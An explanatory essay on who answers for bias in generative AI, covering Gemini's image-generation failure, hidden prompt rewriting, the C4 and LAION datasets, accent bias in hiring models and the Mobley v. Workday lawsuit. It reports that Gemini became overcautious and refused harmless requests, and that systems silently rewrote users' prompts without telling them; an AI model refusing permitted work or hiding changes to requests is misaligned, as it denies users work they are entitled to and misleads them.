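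Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), he wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

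According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, Gemini had been rewriting requests to make the pictures more diverse, as DALL-E 3 had before it. In his post, Raghavan apologised for the results but mentioned only "tuning" and did not tell users that Gemini had rewritten their requests.

Google began allowing pictures of people again in August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google cited better tests and promised users that they would "remain in control of the creative process". Its later model, Imagen 4, was still revising requests automatically when Urman and colleagues tested it in March 2026.

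The episode also influenced American policy. President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", printed in the Federal Register (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and blames the model's training. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), then gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The updated policies must require neutrality terms in contracts for language models and let staff report violations. The guidance keeps the order's exception for ideological judgements that users can readily see, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. That exception gives suppliers a reason to disclose a hidden diversity instruction, but it doesn't address non-ideological cases such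 as the koala.

### Correcting one bias without causing another

An image generator can show diverse people without making Gemini's error. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 60 descriptions of people. Some, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open, while others determine one of them, as "pope" determines gender. The paper scored each system on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attributes shown that are correct, so drawing both male and female popes gives a precision of one half for gender. Recall is the share of the possible attributes that appear, so drawing only male farmers gives a recall of one half for gender.

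Most generators had high precision but low recall, meaning that they rarely drew a female pope but drew too narrow a range of farmers. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but was more prone to Gemini's mistake. The researchers then used a language model to identify which attributes each description left open and vary only those. With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher than Firefly on both measures.

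The test is small, and some of its answers are debatable, such as that a pirate can be of any race but a samurai cannot. Popes and Founding Fathers are much easier cases, and a company with a chatbot as capable as Gemini could presumably have recognised them. Prompt revision can therefore reduce bias as well as add it, depending on the developer's instructions to the language model.

### Who answers for text that users cannot see

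Training data may explain why a language model connects Australia with koalas. The same stereotypes appeared in systems from both OpenAI and Google, which suggests that they are common in training text. But the developer decided to place a language model between the user and the image model, and wrote or commissioned the instructions.

The developer can also find this kind of bias more easily than a preference in a model's parameters, because the revised requests are ordinary text. An employee could read a hundred revised requests about Finland in an afternoon and notice how often they mention snow. The developer therefore has little excuse for missing stereotypes added this way, whereas the preference for Japan was hard to foresee.

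Users can reject a picture with a koala in it, but they cannot know that the system deleted the word "opposition" from their request. OpenAI and Google let businesses that build products on their generators read the revised text, and OpenAI also lets them choose which language model revises requests for GPT-Image. These businesses therefore share some responsibility for what their customers see. Around March 2026, xAI stopped giving its business customers the revised text, although its system still revises requests. A developer that withholds the text keeps the responsibility that its business customers could otherwise have shared.

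Google's case also involves intent, because the company wanted variety. Raghavan wrote that it had not wanted inaccurate historical pictures. The good motive makes the mistake more forgivable, but anyone who tried a few historical requests before the launch would have noticed the problem. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff responsible probably hadn't had the resources to do the work properly in the time available. If he was right, whoever set the schedule is more to blame than the staff.

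Google took some responsibility within days of the complaints by admitting the error, partly explaining it and withdrawing the feature. But public anger is a poor guide to which biases a developer should correct, because a single picture of a Black Nazi soldier is obviously wrong, while a bias toward snowy pictures of Finland becomes visible only across hundreds of requests.

### The defence that some default is unavoidable

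Developers can reply that somebody has to choose a default. A picture of a politician must show a person of some sex and skin colour, even if the request mentions neither. In Gabbrielle Johnson's terms, the request leaves an open question. If the developer does nothing, the image model's existing tendencies will determine the answer. *IMPLICIT-Bench (2026)* describes the same defaults, including a male politician and a Western pub, in four image generators given neutral requests.

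This is a good defence of revising requests in general, and of Google's wish to show different kinds of football players. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking or what they expect, so several varied pictures are more likely to include one that suits them. The argument is weaker when there is only one picture, as with DALL-E 3's family, because one picture cannot show every kind of person.

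This defence applies to skin colour, because a politician must have some, but not to koalas, because the picture need not contain any wildlife. It also does not apply to Gemini's soldiers, since the date and nationality in the request had largely settled what they should look like. Even when a default is needed, that does not justify hiding it. A developer could display the revised text beside the picture and let users edit it. Few people might bother, but those who did could restore the missing word "opposition".

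Developers can't easily excuse this bias by pointing to the extra computing needed to reduce it. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested image generators in which a language model interprets the request under standing instructions from the developer. They replaced those instructions with ones the language model wrote for each request, after considering which stereotypes the request might invite. The new instructions didn't change anything the user had specified. The pictures became less skewed by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, while a standard score for following requests barely changed. The extra step increased computing by 5% in one system and 23% in another. However, the study defined fairness as an equal share for each group, which few people would want for pictures of a named country.

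### Whose standard should a developer use?

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025 about how AI should represent their cultures. When asked to choose the three parts of identity that matter most to culture, 48% of respondents included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. A system that adds details based on a country's name therefore relies on a category that many Nigerians consider secondary.

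The symbols that revision adds are often ones people are proud of, which also complicates the charge of stereotyping. When survey respondents described what was most important in their culture, many named things a tourist would photograph, such as the Eiffel Tower, Neuschwanstein Castle and the Day of the Dead. That doesn't mean people want them in every picture. One respondent in the United Arab Emirates thought AI should never depict the pyramids or other Egyptian monuments, yet DALL-E 3 put pyramids behind "a person doing sports in Egypt".

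The share of respondents who said that AI should never represent some aspects of their culture ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people responded. The researchers overstate this result when they call it a global consensus, because in eight of the 13 countries more people answered no than yes, and in every country at least a fifth were unsure. Respondents also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, so they would presumably accept a picture of a politician without a koala.

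van Liemt and colleagues propose adjusting how often a system refuses requests according to the user's region. This could go wrong in two ways. The user may be in Germany and want a picture of Nigeria, in which case German sensitivities are the wrong guide. More refusals would also repeat part of Gemini's failure, and DALL-E 3's filter shows how unevenly that burden can fall. Consulting members of the culture in the picture makes more sense, and the researchers recommend this too. National averages are a poor substitute, because they hide minorities and the online survey probably missed people with little internet access. In India, it was available only in English.

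Smaller groups can explain which stereotypes matter and why. Reyez-Cruz, Kiden and colleagues (2025), in *Response to call for input for EMRTD Study*, report on workshops with 59 people from 19 countries. Swiss participants recognised the mountains and cheese in the pictures as images their government uses to attract tourists. Irish participants were amused at first that so many pictures included what looked like Guinness, but came to see this as an unhealthy stereotype. Ugandans objected to very rural landscapes that appeared even when the request specified a city, because outsiders might conclude that Uganda has no cities.

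The Ugandan complaint is the most serious of these because the pictures contradicted the request and could mislead people about the country. Switzerland has some of the highest flattening scores in WORLDVIEW, which does not include Uganda. A developer that relied on those scores alone would start by removing the Alps from pictures of Switzerland and would miss the problem with pictures of Uganda.

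## Web text and image collections: what dataset curators answer for

The language model that added koalas to requests about Australia probably learned the association from its training text. Dataset curators choose such text, often years before anyone builds a product with it. C4 is a collection of English web text that researchers at Google assembled in 2019 to train the language model T5. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures. Both use data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying the web since 2008. Both datasets are old, but anyone could download them, so outsiders know far more about them than about the data behind most commercial models.

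### C4 and its list of forbidden words

C4's curators kept only pages that a program classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. They removed lines that had fewer than three words or no final punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, because people can still type it, but removing every page that contains the word also removes pages about sex education.

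In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this blocklist. It had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine, science, law and politics.

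Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with software trained on American tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Software built for tweets may misjudge web pages, though hardly enough to explain such a gap. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the pages. Without the blocklist, it would have made up about 0.11%, so the list worsened an already severe shortage. The rules about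 punctuation and sentence counts favour edited prose and may also have contributed, but they measured only the blocklist's effect.

The text that remained was also skewed. Of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points shrank to 4.5 in articles from the *New York Times* and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera, so a curator's choice of sources affects how the training text portrays a people. A model descended from T5 also favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to choose which of two people was, for example, a bad driver, although Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused this preference.

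### How LAION chose its pictures

Web designers can attach a short description to a picture, called alt text, which screen-reading software reads aloud to blind people. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used alt text as captions. Because many of these descriptions are useless or irrelevant, the curators used CLIP, the OpenAI model that also processes prompts in Stable Diffusion, to score how well each description matched its picture by cosine similarity. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which eliminated about 90% of the original 50 billion.

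This rule tests whether a caption fits its picture, so a degrading caption can pass if CLIP scores it as a good match. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that they inherited CLIP's biases by using it. They tried to remove illegal images but deliberately left in other potentially offensive ones, tagged so that users could decide what to exclude.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined an earlier, smaller collection, LAION-400M. When they entered ordinary words such as "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") into its search tool, it returned pictures from pornographic websites. Of the 37,769 images whose captions contained "Latina", 28.2% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. For "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, the figure was 34.1% of 34,516.

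These counts are rough, since "hot" can also describe food. But of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs, LAION tagged only 164 as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Given what the search tool returned, the tags probably missed a lot of pornography. A model trained on these pairs could learn to associate the names of certain peoples with pornography.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger collection would be cleaner. They used software to flag captions as hateful, aggressive or targeted at a person or group. It flagged 0.298% of a sample from LAION-400M and 0.344% of a sample from the English part of LAION-5B. At that rate, the whole English part would contain about 8 million flagged captions. The rate may have risen because LAION had lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28. Deciding what to flag also involves judgement. The software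 gave a 90% probability of hate to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would consider ordinary political rhetoric.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million pictures of people by perceived gender and race. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related or negative content more often than expected. The dataset also predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on it. This supports Yann LeCun's view that data are the main cause of bias, at least for gender in these models, but it is a correlation and leaves 30% to 40% of the bias unexplained.

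In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the collection offline. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. LAION was looking for illegal images, not trying to change how the captions describe different peoples. The withdrawal also could not affect models that developers had already trained.

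### Whose writing counts as good

Curators have to filter raw web text, but every filter contains a judgement about which text is worth learning from. A blocklist, for example, rejects a word no matter who uses it, even if the word is a slur that its targets have reclaimed.

Curators now rely heavily on quality classifiers, small programs that score a page by its resemblance to examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built a similar classifier and tried it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. In further tests, the scores did not correlate with factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

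In some newer collections, a language model judges the quality of the text. For FineWeb-Edu, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The curators then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. This is a sensible way to find explanations of photosynthesis, but it could give a low score to a well-written family story in dialect. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* that models trained from a Western perspective perpetuate it when they label new data.

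Filters also have unwanted effects. According to Grimmelmann's workshop notes, *GenLaw 2024* (2024), the data researcher Kyle Lo said that removing duplicates can discard many websites' terms of service. A poor classifier may also misjudge a page that mixes scientific English with Chinese pornography. Lo advised building a separate filter for every source. FineWeb2, a 2025 collection covering more than 1,000 languages, similarly sets its thresholds separately for each language. These methods don't guarantee less bias, because the effects of changing how a dataset is built are hard to predict.

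Documentation of recent collections varies widely. When the Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 3 models in November 2025, it also published the training data and the software used to filter it, so others can examine and repeat the process. The leading commercial developers publish nothing comparable, though European law now requires them to publish a summary of their training content.

### The problem of many hands

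Many people contribute to a web collection, as many did to the Therac-25 accidents, but most of the collection's contributors work for different organisations and never meet. The table traces the association between "Latina" and pornography from the web to a finished product.

| Who | What they contribute | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Captions that label women by ethnicity | Their own captions |
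| Common Crawl | Copies of the pages | Which sites it copies |
| OpenAI | CLIP, which judges whether captions fit | CLIP's training data |
| LAION | The cut-off, the tags and the published links | All of these |
| Raters | Scores for attractive pictures, which help LAION select subsets | Their own scores |
| Model developers | A model trained on the collection | The choice of data and the finished model |
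| Deployers | A product that uses the model | The choice of model, the filters and the hidden instructions |

With so many contributors, each can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when the parts interact. For example, a caption that helps people find a pornographic page teaches a model to associate Latin American women with pornography only when someone uses it as training data.

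Dependence on a few large providers is another obstacle. A review on Jotwell warns that some may become "too big to fail", making it politically difficult to hold them to account. CLIP is a small example of this dependence, because Stable Diffusion relied on it both to select training pictures and to interpret requests.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By this standard, LAION and the model developers bear the most responsibility. A website owner sees one site's captions and a rater sees one picture at a time, but LAION could count all the captions containing "Latina", as Birhane and her colleagues did from outside. A developer could also test the finished model.

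*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic and lists nine conditions under which it considers accountability unachievable, including the division of work between organisations. The two collections suggest that dividing the work does not by itself rule out accountability. One team at Google adopted the blocklist, and the curators of LAION-5B set the cut-off at 0.28. It may be impossible to say which of them caused a particular picture, but one can still ask each team to justify its rule.

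### How developers pass responsibility along

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who develop AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always at another point in the supply chain.

People who made general tools placed responsibility on those who would use them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. An engineer who built a translation demonstration from existing components did not take full responsibility for the software framework he had used, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias in translation. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

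But developers closer to the final users also kept their distance. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers. Another participant said that responsible AI was not part of his work, or at least that no one above him had told him to worry about it.

Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also makes it seem professional not to ask where a component came from or whom it will affect. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on these interviews for its claim that people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control.

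One engineer did not stay within those limits. Her team was assigned a project to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person on the team who had looked at the data, which is a good reason for developers to look at the data they train on.

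The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the sample was small, included only one woman and came partly from existing contacts. But companies sometimes behave in the same way. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder notes that OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who labelled traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them. Nike once made a similar argument about the factories that made its shoes.

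### The curators' defences

C4 represents even the web poorly, since its curators discarded about two-thirds of the English pages they started with. This weakens the defense that curators' data merely reflect the world. For every 100 pages hosted in the United States, C4 has 3.4 hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, although both countries have many millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to authorship, because many foreign sites use American servers. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that web data also leave out people with little or no internet access, who make up 37% of the world's population.

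A related defence is that size makes up for poor captions. Birhane and colleagues call this idea "scale beats noise" and attribute it to the Google researchers who created the ALIGN image collection. It is plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel out. But if pornographic sites consistently label women by ethnicity, adding more pages from such sites repeats the pattern.

LAION can also say that it made its collection for research. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended academic use only and clearly warned against using the collection in products without carefully investigating the resulting models. But the same paper presents the publicly available Stable Diffusion as evidence of the collection's usefulness, and thanks Stability AI, which released the model, for financial support. LAION therefore had good reason to expect that people would use the collection for more than research.

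The research defence is stronger as an argument for openness. Critics could examine LAION's captions because LAION published them, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine CLIP's training data. If open curators attract all the criticism, others will learn to keep their data secret. Lo asked at the workshop whether he was taking on too much risk by doing open research, and wanted legal protection for it. Judging LAION more harshly than a company that hides its data would be unfair, but LAION should still explain its choices.

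The remaining defence is that later users chose to train on the collection. How much this excuses a curator depends on whether those users had a real choice. LAION's tags let developers decide what to exclude, and Birhane and colleagues recommend giving them more control by publishing several raw scores for each image-text pair. Someone illustrating children's stories could then set a stricter limit than someone making stock photographs. But developers who rely on unreliable tags are not well informed, and downloading the English part of LAION-5B to check the tags took 6.2 terabytes of storage.

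C4's curators made the choice for everyone by deleting pages. They published software for rebuilding the collection, but running it cost thousands of dollars, and developers had no cheaper option until Dodge and colleagues put an unfiltered version online. A developer who downloaded the standard C4 could not restore the missing African American English, and might not have known it was missing. The curators were responsible for the deletion, but the developer should still have tested the finished model on such text.

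### Does it help that the data are general-purpose?

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model cannot guarantee that nobody will use it harmfully, any more than the developer of a word processor could. He fears that if creators were liable, only big companies with legal teams could afford to make such tools. He would regulate risky applications instead. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports a survey in which one language researcher called a question about negative effects ridiculous because one could ask the same about a hammer. Curators could make this argument even more strongly, since a dataset can go into many models and each model into many products.

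In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why a technology's harmless uses should cancel responsibility for its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when it is persuasive to defend a technology as general-purpose, so in their view generality alone is not an excuse.

The four considerations in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* help separate good uses of this defence from bad ones. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model trained on C4 to write racist leaflets. The curators contributed little to that harm, could not have known about it and could not have stopped it. Howard's comparison fits this case well because the harm comes from misuse.

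The defense that a dataset has many uses works much less well for bias, which appears even when people use the data exactly as the curators intended. Similarly, the developer of a word processor whose spellchecker marks African American English as wrong could not excuse this by saying that customers write all kinds of documents. The curators added the blocklist themselves, controlled it completely, and could have discovered its effects by reading some of the pages it removed. The more general the dataset, the more products can end up with the gaps the blocklist created.

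Curators of a general-purpose dataset can fairly be excused for a skew that matters only in some uses. The website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's collection of patents, including many that software had translated from other languages. This hardly matters for a program that summarises technical reports, but it could make a tool for writing love letters sound odd. The curators could not foresee every such mismatch, but a developer building the letter-writing tool can foresee this one and should choose the data accordingly.

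### What documentation can change

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing its contents, collection process and suitable uses. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" for language data, which also describe the speakers and annotators. Curators of web text can seldom describe the writers, because most pages reveal little about them. Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting which websites the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Reporting what the filters removed is especially useful, because someone who has only the finished collection cannot examine what is missing.

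Curators often leave dataset descriptions incomplete. In a 2024 study, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a description with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. Undocumented data do little harm if nobody uses them. But the section on considerations for using the data, where a curator would discuss bias, had the least content.

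Knowing where annotators come from would help people assess a dataset's cultural bias. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that 75% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a popular platform for labelling data, were in the United States and 16% in India. They recommend that curators publish such figures for each dataset. A developer in Kenya could then see that few of the people who labelled a picture as "wedding" or "breakfast" were likely to be African.

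Documentation is of limited use to readers who lack the background to interpret it. Widder and Nafus interviewed a student building software to detect cancer who did not know how the X-ray machine collected its data or even what it looked like. A longer datasheet would not have filled that gap, but a conversation with a radiographer might have. Widder and Nafus therefore think that people in the supply chain need working relationships as well as documentation.

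A datasheet also doesn't change the data. If C4's datasheet had reported that the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English, those pages would still have been missing. But every developer who read it would have known about the gap, and could no longer have blamed the curators alone for a model that handled the dialect badly.

Curators can change the data by involving the people it describes. Mihalcea and colleagues cite MaRVL and CVQA, two collections for which native speakers helped choose the concepts, questions and pictures. This is far too slow for billions of captions, but it is feasible for the much smaller sets of examples that developers use in post-training and testing, and for checking a few hundred of the pages that a filter is about to delete.

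## Hiring tools and accented speech: discrimination law when the software has no intent

Someone can miss out on a job because of skewed training data when an employer uses a model to judge applicants. In a University of Washington study from November 2026, models from Google and OpenAI scored job interviews, talks and English tests in five accents. They generally ranked the Chinese and Nigerian accents lowest, although the content was the same. An English test examiner may have reason to mark pronunciation, but an accent is a poor guide to how well someone would do most jobs.

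Nobody at either company is known to have wanted this result. An applicant who lost a job because of it might still have a claim under American law, since one of the two main kinds of employment discrimination does not require intent.

### Separating an accent from the words

Applicants with different accents also give different answers, so a gap between their scores may have nothing to do with how they sound. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) addresses this by using cloned voices to give each model the same words in six accents. The models gave advice and did not score applicants. On a five-point scale, the average helpfulness of LFM2-Audio's advice was 0.59 points higher for Southern British accents, which got the most helpful advice, than for Eastern European ones. The largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14 points.

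When an evaluator compared the answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European speakers won 31.6% of the time and lost overall to the answers for every other accent. But 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties, so the models' tone would have given a speaker no reason to suspect that the advice was worse.

*VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people and found less cause for concern in hiring. On one set of 24 speakers, its measure of accent bias averaged 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, the lowest of five tasks. This seems to conflict with the University of Washington result, but a written review may not show a small difference that a numerical score would. An employer therefore can't assume a model is fair in interviews because it did well on another task, or even on another version of the same task.

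Some hiring tools don't directly judge how applicants sound. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), many of the largest American companies use HireVue, which transcribes applicants' recorded answers and scores them. An accent can still lower the score if the software mishears words. Applicants' wording may also count against them. *Invisible Filters* (2025) used language models to score transcripts of interviews with 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian transcripts scored lower even without names, and the gap was linked to features such as sentence complexity. Since the two groups gave different answers, some of the gap could reflect the quality of the answers.

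### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or national origin. It requires intent but not hostility. An employer who rejects women because customers prefer men commits disparate treatment, even if he has nothing against women.

Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another, without an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and it could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work. The Court held that good intentions were no defence. In 1991 Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law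 on employment discrimination.

An applicant who claims disparate impact must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Disparate impact is much easier for employers to justify than disparate treatment.

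Courts have applied similar reasoning to human judgements of accents. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled that the city could reject a Filipino applicant for a job serving the public at a counter because it believed his accent would make him hard to understand. The court also held that an accent can justify a rejection only if it materially interferes with the work. An employer would have trouble meeting that condition if its model marked down a Nigerian accountant for having an accent, particularly if the model had transcribed every word correctly.

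A small gap in average scores can exclude many people. Suppose two groups' interview scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, one group averages 70 and the other 67, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80. About 15.9% of the first group and 9.7% of the second will pass, so the second group's pass rate is 61% of the first's. As a rule of thumb, American regulators often treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

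Whether an audit finds racial disparities depends on how it combines the results. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a set of hiring assessments. Earlier audits had combined the results for many jobs and found no significant racial disparities. Invented figures for two jobs show how this can happen.

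| Job | Asian applicants who passed | White applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Asian applicants do worse than white applicants in both jobs, but the two groups' totals are equal because more Asian applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. At the white applicants' rates, 240 Asian applicants would have passed for job A and 40 for job B, which is 80 more than did. In the study, the shortfall for Asian job seekers was about 29,000 applications when measured against the most successful group for each position, the largest of any racial group. A company that relied on the earlier audits might honestly have believed its tool was fair.

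### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to over 11,500 organisations, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that used the software. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and has been rejected every time.

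The case concerns software that screens and ranks applications, not necessarily with generative models. One disputed feature compares a CV with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application matches a position, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. The legal questions would be much the same if a language model did this work.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. That July, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that only employees can bring disparate impact claims based on age (HR Dive, 2026). She also dismissed some claims, which the plaintiffs then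 revised, and in June she let most of them proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination by race or age | Out since July 2024 |
| Workday is liable as an employment agency | Out since July 2024 |
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability, with Workday as the employers' agent | Continues |
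| Discrimination under California law | Out in March 2026, back in June |
| Screening by signs of illness, such as gaps in employment | Out in March 2026, back in June |
| Discrimination against Asian Americans | Out since June 2026, because the plaintiffs had added it improperly |

### Why a software vendor can be an employer's agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company to whom the employer has handed over part of its own job. This definition does not depend on whether software has aims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) holds that Workday could be an agent if its customers let its software reject applicants or move them forward, because employers have traditionally done this themselves. The order also holds that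 Workday was not an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

Lin drew on an earlier case about retirement benefits. An outside administrator had calculated the benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, and was liable as the employer's agent. Lin thought it would be odd if the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. What matters legally is the task the employer delegated, not whether a person or a machine performs it.

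She also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers do not. The lawyer conceded that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for it. The vendor in this example is plainly to blame, so the case resembles the responsibility gaps that Matthias described only on the surface. Lin's reading of the statute closes the gap in liability that Workday's reading would have created.

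Lin decided only that Mobley's account was plausible enough for the case to continue. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, which suggests that no recruiter had read his application. The speed doesn't show that the software was biased, because an employer's simple rule, such as a required licence, could reject someone just as fast. Lin based her inference on such timings together with the number of rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data.

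### What remains undecided

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent far more in nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that each customer enables and configures the features itself, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people could still sue individually, but few would find it worth the cost.

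Workday argues that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that did not. This argument would be stronger if it compared rates, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. It would be more informative to know whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on.

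That may be hard to find out for age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Workday presents it as a virtue that its tools are not trained to use or even identify protected characteristics, but the lack of that information also makes a disparity difficult to prove. Age could still be estimated from other details, such as the 1995 graduation year on Mobley's CV.

Workday also says that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. This defence becomes weaker the more closely they follow the software. The University of Washington (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated language models, and their choices mirrored the models' biases. A real recruiter has more at stake and may know the job better, but also has more applications to get through. A final human decision therefore does not show that the software made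 no difference, and both the employer and the vendor may have contributed to the outcome.

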